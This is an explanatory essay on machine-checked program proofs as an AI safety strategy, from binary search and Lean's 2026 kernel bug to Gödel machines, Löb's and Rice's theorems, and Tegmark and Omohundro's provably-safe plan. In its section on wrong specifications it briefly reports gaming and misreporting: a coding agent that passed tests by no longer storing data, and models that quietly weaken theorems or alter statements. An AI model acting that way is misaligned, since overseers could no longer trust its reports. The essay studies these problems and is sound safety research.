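# Machine-checked proofs of program correctness as a safety strategy for AI

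## What a machine-checked proof of a program establishes

Formal verification is the practice of proving, as a mathematical theorem, that a computer program meets its specification, which is a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must or must not do. The theorem holds for every input the specification covers, including inputs nobody thought to try. For decades the method was a specialty, used mainly on software where a fault is very expensive, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and encryption code. Interest has grown now that AI models can write both programs and proofs, and some researchers propose using formal verification to make AI itself safe.

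Unlike a proof on paper, which skips steps that a competent reader can fill in, a formal proof includes every step. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, but there are far too many steps, so a program called a proof checker does it. The checker is usually part of a proof assistant, which also helps people or AI models write the proof. Two widely used proof assistants are Lean and Rocq (known until 2025 as Coq). The first proof assistant, Automath, dates from 1967, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

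*Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides by the creator of the Lean system, gives a small example. A number n is defined as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1, so to prove that 3 is odd, one has to supply a value for k. The checker accepts the proof if k is 1 and rejects it if k is 2, because 2k + 1 is then 5. Proofs about real programs can run to many thousands of lines, but the checker's work on each step is about as mechanical as this.

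A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer. A single failure shows that the program is wrong, but Bertrand Meyer notes in *Getting a Program Right (7)* that even after a million successes, the next test might fail. Testing every input is infeasible, since an array of only ten 32-bit numbers can take 2^320 different values, or about 10^96. A verifier instead analyzes the program's text without running it.

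### Binary search, proved correct

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. The idea is simple, but the code is easy to get wrong. *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) recounts that Jon Bentley used to assign it to professional programmers at IBM and Bell Labs, and that roughly 90% of them still had bugs in their code after half an hour of testing and fixing. A 1988 study found correct binary search code in only 5 of 20 textbooks.

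The program receives an array A, with entries at positions 0 to n − 1, and a key to look for. The specification requires the caller to supply A in ascending order. It also requires that if the program returns a position, the key is at that position, and if it returns −1, the key is nowhere in A.

```
lo = 0
hi = n - 1
while lo <= hi:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2          (rounded down)
    if A[mid] < key:       lo = mid + 1
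    else if A[mid] > key:  hi = mid - 1
    else:                  return mid
return -1
```

When the array is 3, 8, 12, 20, 31, 44, 57 and the key is 31, mid starts at 3. The entry there is 20, which is too small, so lo becomes 4. Then mid is 5 and the entry is 44, which is too large, so hi becomes 4. Now mid is 4, the entry is 31, and the program returns 4.

That was one test, whereas the proof for all arrays and all keys depends on an invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass through the loop. The invariant here is that if the key is in A, it lies between positions lo and hi, inclusive. A second condition is that lo never drops below 0 and hi never rises above n − 1.

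At the start lo is 0 and hi is n − 1, so "between lo and hi" means the whole array and the invariant holds trivially. Now suppose it holds at the beginning of some pass, with lo ≤ hi. The average of two numbers lies between them, so lo ≤ mid ≤ hi, and mid is a valid position in the array. If A[mid] is smaller than the key, then every entry before mid is smaller too, because the array is in ascending order. The key, if present, must therefore lie between mid + 1 and hi, so setting lo to mid + 1 preserves the invariant. If A[mid] is larger than the key, the same reasoning rules out mid and everything after it, so setting hi to mid − 1 preserves the invariant. If A[mid] equals the key, the program returns mid, which is correct. This is a proof by induction, with the starting values as the base case and one pass of the loop as the induction step.

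The proof must also show that the loop ends. The number of positions left to search is hi − lo + 1, which starts at n. Every pass that does not return an answer rules out at least the position mid, so this number falls by at least one each time, and the loop ends after at most n passes. If the number reaches zero, lo has passed hi and no positions remain. By the invariant, the key is then not in the array, and the program correctly returns −1.

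### The bug that the proof missed

Every step of that argument is valid, but the program still fails on real computers because of the line that computes mid. Many languages store a whole number in 32 bits, which can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647, and on most machines a larger sum wraps round to the negative end of the range. For example, a search over part of a very large array might run from lo = 2,000,000,000 to hi = 2,100,000,000. Both numbers fit in 32 bits, but their sum, 4,100,000,000, wraps round to −194,967,296. Half of that is −97,483,648, which is not a position in the array. The proof relied on the average of two numbers lying between them, which is true of mathematical integers but not always of the 32-bit integers the program uses.

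Joshua Bloch's *Extra, Extra* (2006), a post on Google's research blog, made this bug famous. Bloch had written the binary search in Java's standard library, where the faulty line remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The same mistake was in *Programming Pearls*, the 1986 book in which Bentley proved the program correct and then tested it. It went unnoticed there for two decades because triggering it takes an array of roughly a billion entries. The usual fix is to compute mid as lo + (hi − lo)/2, which never leaves the range. Bloch's fix for C needed a correction in 2008, after a reader pointed out that the C standard did not guarantee its result.

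Bentley did not notice the bug, but his original column called the proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asked how one would show that the program is free of errors such as "word overflow". Meyer quotes the column in a companion article for CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery.

Bloch concluded that a program must be tested even if it has been proved correct. The history only partly supports this. Bentley did test the program, and hardly anyone in the 1980s could have tested it on a billion entries. Attempting a proof about 32-bit numbers does expose the bug. Dasdan wrote the search in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and added an assertion that the sum of the two bounds stays within the 32-bit range. The verifier rejected the old line and accepted the repaired one. But Dasdan had to know to add that assertion. Dafny's ordinary integers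 also have no upper limit, so without the assertion the faulty program would have passed, as it did in 1986.

### The trusted base

Python's standard library still computes the midpoint the old way, as Dasdan also notes. This does no harm, because Python's integers grow as needed. So whether the line is a bug depends on what the plus sign means in the language. A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what each instruction of a language or processor does. Every proof about a program relies on one, although nobody had written down the one that Bentley's proof relied on.

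A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. It includes the semantics, the specification, any model of the program's surroundings, the proof checker, and the hardware. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes the trusted base of OSS-Verify, a project that verifies open-source libraries as compiled machine code. That base includes the specification, a formal semantics of RISC-V (a processor design) and of single-threaded Linux processes, the Rocq proof checker, and the compiler, operating system and hardware that the checker depends on.

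Other projects have longer lists of assumptions. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports proofs about SymCrypt, Microsoft's encryption library. The code is in Rust and the proofs are in Lean, so the two programs that translate between them, Charon and Aeneas, have to be right as well. Other software must also call the proven functions only under the conditions the theorems require. For example, the theorem about binary search guarantees nothing if the array is unsorted. Listing these assumptions shows anyone who doubts the result where to look.

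### Proof assistants and solver-based verifiers

The two main families of formal verification tools differ in who or what finds the proof and in how much software users have to trust. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI model builds the proof, usually with short commands called tactics that simplify the goal until nothing remains to prove. The assistant expands these commands into a complete proof, and its small core, the kernel, checks every step. Because of this check, bugs elsewhere in the assistant don't put the theorem at risk.

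Solver-based verifiers such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust, require less work from their users. The programmer writes the specification and the invariants next to the code. The tool translates these into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, typically Z3, which searches for a proof automatically. For binary search, Dasdan had to supply little more than the invariant and an expression that shrinks on every pass through the loop.

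Since no algorithm can settle every mathematical statement, solvers sometimes fail to reach an answer, even on simple problems. The running example in *The Design of an Interactive Proof Mode for Dafny* (Leino and Timon, 2025) is the statement that x(x + 1) is always even, which Dafny cannot prove unaided. The paper's remedy is to let the user complete the proof with tactics, as in Lean, which makes the two families of tools more alike.

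Solvers are convenient, but using one means taking more on trust. Z3 and CVC5 each have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and nobody has proved either of them correct, as *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) points out in explaining a move from those solvers to Lean. Some solvers can produce a certificate that a kernel then checks. Even then, one may have to trust the translation of the problem into the solver's input, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems.

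### Wrong proofs and wrong specifications

A checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so AI models can be useful here even when nobody trusts them. Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model hallucinates nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The SymCrypt project takes this approach, and AI agents write most of its proofs.

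An agent might alter the statement it is supposed to prove, or add an axiom that makes the proof easier. To guard against this, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open mathematical problems, keeps its own copy of each statement and checks submissions with a tool called Comparator. The tool compiles each submission in isolation and accepts it only if it proves the identical statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel's check from scratch.

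All this assumes that the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In July 2026, Lean's kernel turned out to be unsound. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about a simple procedure on whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes this to a missing check in the kernel. A second, independently written checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof because the version in use had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the bug report.

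Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical that extra checkers help much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem reported that a search with an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

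Lean has since added four more checkers to its standard distribution (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with its own proof of consistency, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote under close supervision. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and a compiler bug could still undermine the result. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche, among other tools, to check it. Joachim Breitner, who supervised Claude's work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a checker bug without being asked to.

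Using more checkers does not protect against a wrong specification. Suppose someone writes the specification of binary search but forgets its last clause, so it requires only that any position the program returns contains the key. A program that always returns −1 then meets the specification, and its proof is a single line. The checker correctly accepts this proof because the theorem is true. A specification is called vacuous if it is so weak that a useless or wrong program satisfies it.

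In a recent, larger example from mathematics, OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have concluded that Lean had checked the main theorem.

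With programs, the omission can be harder to spot. Ben Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed its tests, and it could also have been proved correct if the specification had left out storage. AI models also sometimes weaken a theorem without saying so to make it easier to prove, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns. Comparing the theorem with a trusted copy prevents this, but a person must have written that copy, or at least read it closely and confirmed that it says what they meant.

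### What a proof about an AI system could be about

An AI system includes a lot of ordinary software, such as the operating system it runs on, the libraries that read its files, and the encryption on its connections. Proofs about this software work as they do for binary search. The semantics of the languages and processors involved can be written down, and useful specifications can be written for many of the components.

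The model itself consists of a very long list of numbers, the weights, which are set by training rather than written by a programmer. The arithmetic that turns an input into an output is exactly defined, so theorems about it are possible. But nobody has a formal specification of what makes an answer honest, or what makes a picture a picture of a stop sign. Researchers therefore tend to prove narrower properties, for instance that small changes to an input don't change the network's classification.

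One can also prove something about the actions a model may take, without proving anything about the model itself. When an AI agent tries to delete a file or send a payment, an ordinary program can check the request first and block it if it breaks a written rule. The proof shows that this program enforces the rules, and it holds however the model behaves, as long as every request has to go through the check. The check prevents only the harms that the rules describe.

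The most ambitious proposals aim to prove that nothing the system does will lead to some stated harm in the world. Such a proof needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The world model becomes part of the trusted base, as the meaning of the plus sign was for binary search. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does, but people, economies and diseases have no manual, so whoever writes the world model has to define how they behave.

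## The proposal that AI should run only proven code

The most ambitious use of formal verification would prevent an AI system from starting, or changing itself, until a checker had accepted a proof that the result was safe. An early form of this idea was a design for a self-improving machine, and the logical problems with that design still come up in arguments about proving AI safe.

### The Gödel machine

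The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. One part of the program deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. Another part, a proof searcher, generates replacement programs, each paired with a candidate proof. It continues until it finds a proof that switching to the replacement now would give the machine a higher expected total reward over its remaining lifetime than leaving the code as it is. The machine then runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

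The required theorem also accounts for later improvements. If the old code would soon find an even better replacement, keeping the old code for now is worth more than switching, so the theorem is false. Schmidhuber concludes that any switch the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources.

The axioms are the machine's trusted base. They describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, and whatever the designers know about the environment. Under one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, a 64-bit counter that points to the next instruction goes up by one at each step, unless the program jumps elsewhere or the counter has reached its limit. This axiom allows for overflow, which Bentley's proof of binary search did not. Axioms about the environment are harder to write. Schmidhuber allows the environment to be unknown as long as it belongs to a stated set of possible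 environments, but someone still has to choose that set.

The machine must also reject every improvement it cannot prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also has limited time to search for proofs. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, remarking that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, humans can't do much either. But engineers often adopt changes without such a proof because they worked well in trials.

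Recent systems named after the Gödel machine drop its requirement that each change be proven useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that modify their own code. It calls the proof requirement impractical and relies on experiments instead. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues also study agents that edit their own code, and report a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps a weaker guarantee. Each update needs a statistical certificate, and the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below a level set by the user. This guarantee holds only if the statistical tests are valid, and it covers only the objective they measure.

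### Löb's theorem

If a Gödel machine's replacement program keeps a proof searcher, it will rewrite itself again when it finds a suitable proof. Justifying the first rewrite therefore requires some reason to expect later ones to be improvements, and the obvious reason is that whatever the replacement proves is true. But a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that the first program cannot prove this if both programs use the same consistent proof system.

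Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, with enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs. "T proves P" means that P has a proof from T's axioms. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P. T therefore proves that conditional only when it also proves P itself, even though the conditional just expresses that T's proofs of P are reliable.

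The argument uses a self-referential sentence L that is provably equivalent in T to "if L is provable, then P". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then "if L is provable, then P" has a proof too, because it is equivalent to L. "L is provable" also has a proof, since T can express the checking of a proof. Together these give a proof of P. All of this reasoning fits inside T, so T proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
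2. By assumption, T proves "if P is provable, then P". Combined with step 1, this gives "if L is provable, then P".
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. Since L has a proof, T proves "L is provable". With step 2, T proves P.

If P is the statement 0 = 1, the conditional means that T cannot prove 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. If T proved its own consistency, it would therefore also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

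*Working through a small tiling result*, a 2025 post by James Payor, shows what this means for successors in a toy problem. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it receives, as its successor. The program and all later successors should take the chocolate. A program is good if, in every chain of successors that starts with it, every program takes the chocolate. The natural design takes the chocolate when offered, and it accepts a successor Y only if T proves Y is good.

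If T's proofs are reliable, a program with this design is good, but it cannot accept an exact copy of itself. Accepting the copy would require T to prove that every program T proves good really is good. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. T would then prove "if T proves Y is good, then Y is good", so by Löb's theorem T would prove that Y is good, which is false.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve successors similar to themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. One way around the obstacle is for each agent to use a weaker theory than its predecessor, since a strong theory can prove a weaker one consistent. But each generation can then prove less than the last, and eventually the chain has to stop.

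Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline. One is an endless series of theories, T0, T1, T2 and so on, in which each theory Tn accepts the proofs of the next if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. T0 can confirm this condition for any particular number but cannot prove it for all numbers at once, which blocks the paradox. As a side effect, T0 proves that set theory is inconsistent, which would be a strange thing for an AI to believe. The other construction introduces an unknown number k. If an action is proven safe for k steps, the parent can conclude only that it is safe for k − 1. It's unclear what k would mean for an actual agent, and the paper presented neither construction as a realistic design.

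Later replies change the logic or replace certainty with probability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referring sentences, and proposes two replacements. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents that maximize expected utility have no incentive to modify themselves. One proof assumes that the agent's separate decisions are already well coordinated, an assumption they call unjustifiable.

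Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares worked on this problem and surveyed the early results for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In their abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they wrote that real agents were unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs.

Payor's remedy is to prove something weaker. A program is good in this weaker sense if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in the same sense. The program can easily prove this about itself, because it accepts only successors with such proofs. Payor calls the remedy brittle, but verified software already works in a similar way.

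The binary search proof concerns arrays and positions, not provability, so Löb's theorem doesn't affect it. The people who run the proof checker rely on its axioms from outside the formal system, which the theorem does not rule out. For each new version of the program, they give the same checker a new proof.

The obstacle returns if the program being judged also judges other programs. For example, an operating system might start any program whose proof of safety the checker accepts. Nobody can prove in T that everything this system runs is safe, since that would mean proving in T that T's proofs of safety are reliable. One can still prove that the system never runs a program without an accepted proof, but the reliability of the axioms and the checker then stays in the trusted base. As a result, the system cannot adopt stronger axioms or a new checker on its own authority, which may well be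 an advantage for AI safety.

### Rice's theorem

People who argue that nobody can verify an AI system often cite a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

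To see why, suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "launch". Given any program Q, one could write a second program that runs Q with its output hidden and then prints "launch". The second program prints the word only if Q stops, so the algorithm would reveal whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every Q. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) gives a more direct version of the argument, in which an AI model behaves in whichever way makes the verifier's verdict about it wrong.

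*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) infers from Rice's theorem that evaluating any nontrivial alignment property of a fully general AI is undecidable. This conclusion is too strong if it refers to one particular system. A question is undecidable when no single method can answer it for every program in an infinite set. For one program, the answer is yes or no, and there may be a proof of it, as there is for the correctness of binary search.

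Rice's theorem rules out any single method that is right about every program. It allows methods that sometimes give up, and programmers can write programs with a proof in mind from the start. A rule that only proven code may run fits well with this limit. Nobody has to decide the hard cases, because a program without a proof doesn't run, even if it is safe.

Rejecting safe programs is a drawback of the proposal, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that it is unavoidable, because in any fixed theory some true statements about the safety of AI systems have no proof. How much this matters depends on whether developers can write a different, provable program that does the same job. They can for binary search, but nobody knows whether they can for a large language model.

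*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites computational limits as a reason to doubt general guarantees of alignment. But it describes them as worst-case results and allows that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. It also cites a 2021 finding that if a system is expressive enough, no algorithm can always tell, while the system is running, whether its next action will do harm. So monitoring an AI system instead of verifying it in advance does not avoid these limits.

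### A limit from Kolmogorov complexity

Munawar Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a different limit, which applies to single actions of an AI system. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

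Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output should obey. P(x) is the statement that the output obeys the policy, and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The theorem is that if a theory T proves only true statements and a computer can list its proofs one by one, then for all sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

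Suppose T proved such statements for arbitrarily large n. Then, for any such n, a program could go through T's proofs in order until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the x in that statement. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes little space to write down (one million takes only 20 bits). For large n, the program is therefore much shorter than n bits. But it prints x, so K(x) is less than n, which contradicts the statement that T proved.

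This argument does not depend on the policy. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a theory cannot prove K(x) > n once n is large enough, and adding "P(x) and" to an unprovable statement does not make it provable. Hasan's corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all policy-compliant instances above a given complexity does not follow, because a verifier can prove that an output obeys the policy without proving anything about complexity. For example, if the policy is that a car must not be told to exceed 50 km/h, the verifier only has to compare the commanded speed with that limit, however complex the camera image in the input is.

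The theorem therefore rules out proofs that an instance is both compliant and highly complex, but people only need a proof that it is compliant. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, which is sensible. But those proofs would also need a fixed theory and a checker, so if the corollary were true as stated, it would count against this remedy too.

### Omohundro's step-by-step strategy

These theorems don't rule out building AI systems from parts designed to be proved safe. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed doing this in stages. His premise is that people should have a very convincing argument that an advanced AI system is safe before they deploy it. An AI that learned human morality from rewards and punishments might be safe, but it is hard to see how anyone could be sure enough to deploy it. Omohundro writes that a rigorously correct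 argument for safety is a mathematical proof.

The "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy" is to build a sequence of increasingly powerful systems, with provable confidence in safety at every step. The early systems are tightly constrained, which keeps their specifications simple. They run only on specified hardware, use no more than their allotted resources, do not copy themselves on their own initiative and do not improve themselves in uncontrolled ways. Once the foundations are secure, the systems can help with verification.

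A limit on memory or computing time is easy to state formally. "Uncontrolled" self-improvement would first have to be defined, but it is also a property of software. Most of the difficulty lies in writing specifications for systems that act in the world, which Omohundro left for later.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan

Eight years later, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark published a fuller plan, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). In it, people write the specification with help from AI, and then AI writes the program and searches for a proof that the program meets the specification.

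Finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but splitting the proof into parts can make the search much smaller. If a whole proof has about 2^40 candidates, or a trillion, then two halves that can be searched separately have about 2^20 each, or two million in total. Checking a proof is quick and simple. A checker for Metamath, a minimal proof language, takes about 300 lines of Python. People would need to understand only the specification and the checker, not the proof. In 2023 the proposal relied on a forecast that AI would soon become good at proving things about programs. The forecast has held up well, as AI agents now write most of the proofs for Microsoft's encryption library.

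Tegmark and Omohundro think that neural networks are too messy to verify, so the program that runs would usually be ordinary software. They argue that networks are better at learning, but that once training is over, ordinary software could do the same computation as efficiently. AI would therefore study the trained network, extract what it has learned and write it out as readable code. They concede that an AI may need to be roughly as intelligent as a human before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code, in which case the method might come too late. Their other option is to have a separate AI examine the network.

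Finally, powerful hardware would not run anything without a proof. This relies on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that it will satisfy some specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running it, so it doesn't matter who sent the program. Early proofs covered fairly simple properties such as type safety, which means that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the method to whatever safety requirements society agrees on. Checking need not slow programs down much, because an operating system can keep a record of the proofs it has already accepted.

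The proposal also includes proof checks in physical devices. If a terrorist group tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, the attack should fail at several points. Chips would not run uncertified AI, DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and drones would not take off without one. The first things to secure would be nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the chips that run AI and the factories that make those chips.

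Some of the proposed rules are much harder to specify than others. One proposal is a chip that stops working unless it receives a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut down an AI system by withholding them. Engineers could specify that chip without defining harm, but they would need a very good definition of harm to specify "safe for humans".

Training is also a problem for the plan. A network has to run many times before anyone can extract code from it, and nobody has proved much about what it will do during those runs. Either the hardware has to exempt training, which weakens the rule, or someone has to prove that the training program keeps the network confined.

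### What the theorem is about

The plan's central argument is that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Taken literally, this is true, but a proof shows that something is impossible only within a mathematical description. Bentley's proof of binary search assumed integers without an upper limit, so the overflow did not contradict it.

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a similar attack on hardware, in which someone hides a capacitor in a computer chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a backdoor. The processor's formal semantics covers its registers and memory but not the capacitor, so every proof about the software would still be valid while an attacker took over the machine. They want to prevent this with proofs about manufacturing and with chips that are easier to inspect. They list tamper detection, trustworthy sensors and limits on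 the error of physical models among the unsolved problems.

In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark requires harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics. Those laws contain no concept of harm, so someone would have to define the harm in physical terms and then prove that nothing the system can do leads to it.

The argument also requires the proof checker to be correct. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem, but in July 2026 Lean accepted a false theorem. Checker errors are a smaller worry than an incomplete description of the world. Independent checkers help catch them, and a checker of a few hundred lines is short enough for many people to read closely, but no comparable method exists for checking that such a description is complete.

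Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that systems without a proof of safety are dangerous. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem), which states that if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proven from those axioms. Because computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

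If the axioms describe a finite machine completely, any property it has can in principle be proved by checking every state. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,600,000,000 states, and even the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find a proof does not mean the system has a flaw. If the axioms leave something open, such as how the people around the machine behave, the lack of a proof shows only that the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, and it may still hold in the actual world.

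### The case that formal verification is overrated

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs and has about a million users. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one approach among several but argues that many papers claim too much for it.

One objection is that even a small AI model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the weights as exact real numbers would make verification easier, but computers round them, so the conclusions would not apply to the actual model.

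Tegmark and Omohundro mostly accept that neural networks are hard to verify, which is why they want to run code extracted from them instead. The dispute is about how much of a network's ability the extracted code would keep. In Tegmark's example, an automated method turned a small network that had learned to add binary numbers into a Python program that Dafny could verify. People already knew a short algorithm for addition, but there may be none for holding a conversation. Tegmark expects that most of a large language model's weights store facts, which would leave a much smaller set of algorithms to verify. If he is wrong, the extracted code could be as hard to verify as the network.

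Hatfield-Dodds also objects to proofs about the outside world. Proposals such as Guaranteed Safe AI base these proofs on a world model, which only shifts the problem to showing that the model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have people work directly on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

The main example is the DNA synthesis machine. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a piece of DNA is safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The proof would have to include quantum chemistry and cover the human body, where scientists cannot yet account for a large share of the RNA. A machine could provably refuse every sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, but this guarantee is much weaker because it would miss a new virus.

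Tegmark and Omohundro had already answered a general form of this objection. They say it is not too early to work on provable safety, even though nobody can yet specify "don't harm humans", because many useful requirements are easy to specify. Their example is that nobody should be able to get into a computer without valid credentials. This is a good reason to verify computer security, but it doesn't support the claim that DNA machines could require proofs of safety.

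Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for safety work on capable AI. Explicitly written software is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so a developer who uses only proven code will be at a disadvantage. Others will keep building learned systems, and someone will have to deal with their risks. Researchers who wanted working self-improvement later dropped the Gödel machine's proofs, which fits this prediction.

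Hatfield-Dodds argues that restricting AI to the role of a tool would not be stable either. Someone can turn the tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, having it answer in commands for a robot, and repeating the question in a loop.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark responds to the problem of competition by calling for a legal ban on artificial general intelligence without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. Tegmark compares this to the rule that companies may not sell a drug without figures on its side effects. Tegmark and Omohundro also compare their plan to drug approval, except that hardware would enforce the rules automatically. Under such a law, the loop that turns a tool into an agent would also need a proof, but the proof would rule out only what the specification forbids.

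The comparison with drugs supports quantitative bounds better than it supports proof, because regulators approve drugs using statistics from clinical trials. Tegmark and Omohundro would say that statistics are not enough for AI, because tests can reveal problems but cannot show that there are none. They have a point where attackers are involved, since people will search for the inputs that an AI test missed, while nobody is searching for the patients that a drug trial missed. Still, a law that demands quantitative bounds would be far easier to write, since developers could comply with it for systems that nobody knows how to verify. A rule that only proven code may run would also need the cooperation of nearly every maker of powerful chips, and it would not cover the chips already in use.

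The two sides agree that proofs are useful for ordinary software such as operating systems and encryption, where specifications are feasible to write and a fault can do serious damage. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited seL4, an entire operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, but noted that the proof had required a "gargantuan effort" from people.

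## The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler, proved by hand

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, for a program of roughly 8,700 lines. A team in Sydney finished it in July 2009, when people had to write such proofs by hand. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how much effort each part took and what it revealed.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and what every other program may do. Nothing limits the damage that a single bug in the kernel can cause. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does very little. It keeps programs apart, passes messages between them and divides up processor time, while device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. To use almost any of its services, a program must hold a capability, which is a token that refers to an object and lists what the holder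 may do with that object.

### Refinement

The team wrote three increasingly detailed descriptions of the kernel and proved that each one behaves only in ways the previous one allows. Computer scientists call this relation "refinement".

The top description, the abstract specification, covers what the kernel does but not how. For example, it lets the kernel choose any ready thread (a strand of a running program) to run next, or an idle thread that does nothing. The executable specification adds the method, which is to keep a queue of threads for each priority level and search the queues from the highest priority down. Programmers wrote a prototype of the kernel in the language Haskell, and a translator turned it into this second specification inside the proof assistant Isabelle. The third description is the C code, with its pointers and tightly packed bits.

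A priority search always picks a ready thread or the idle thread, and the abstract specification permits either. A scheduler that sometimes picked a thread still waiting for a message would not be a refinement of that specification.

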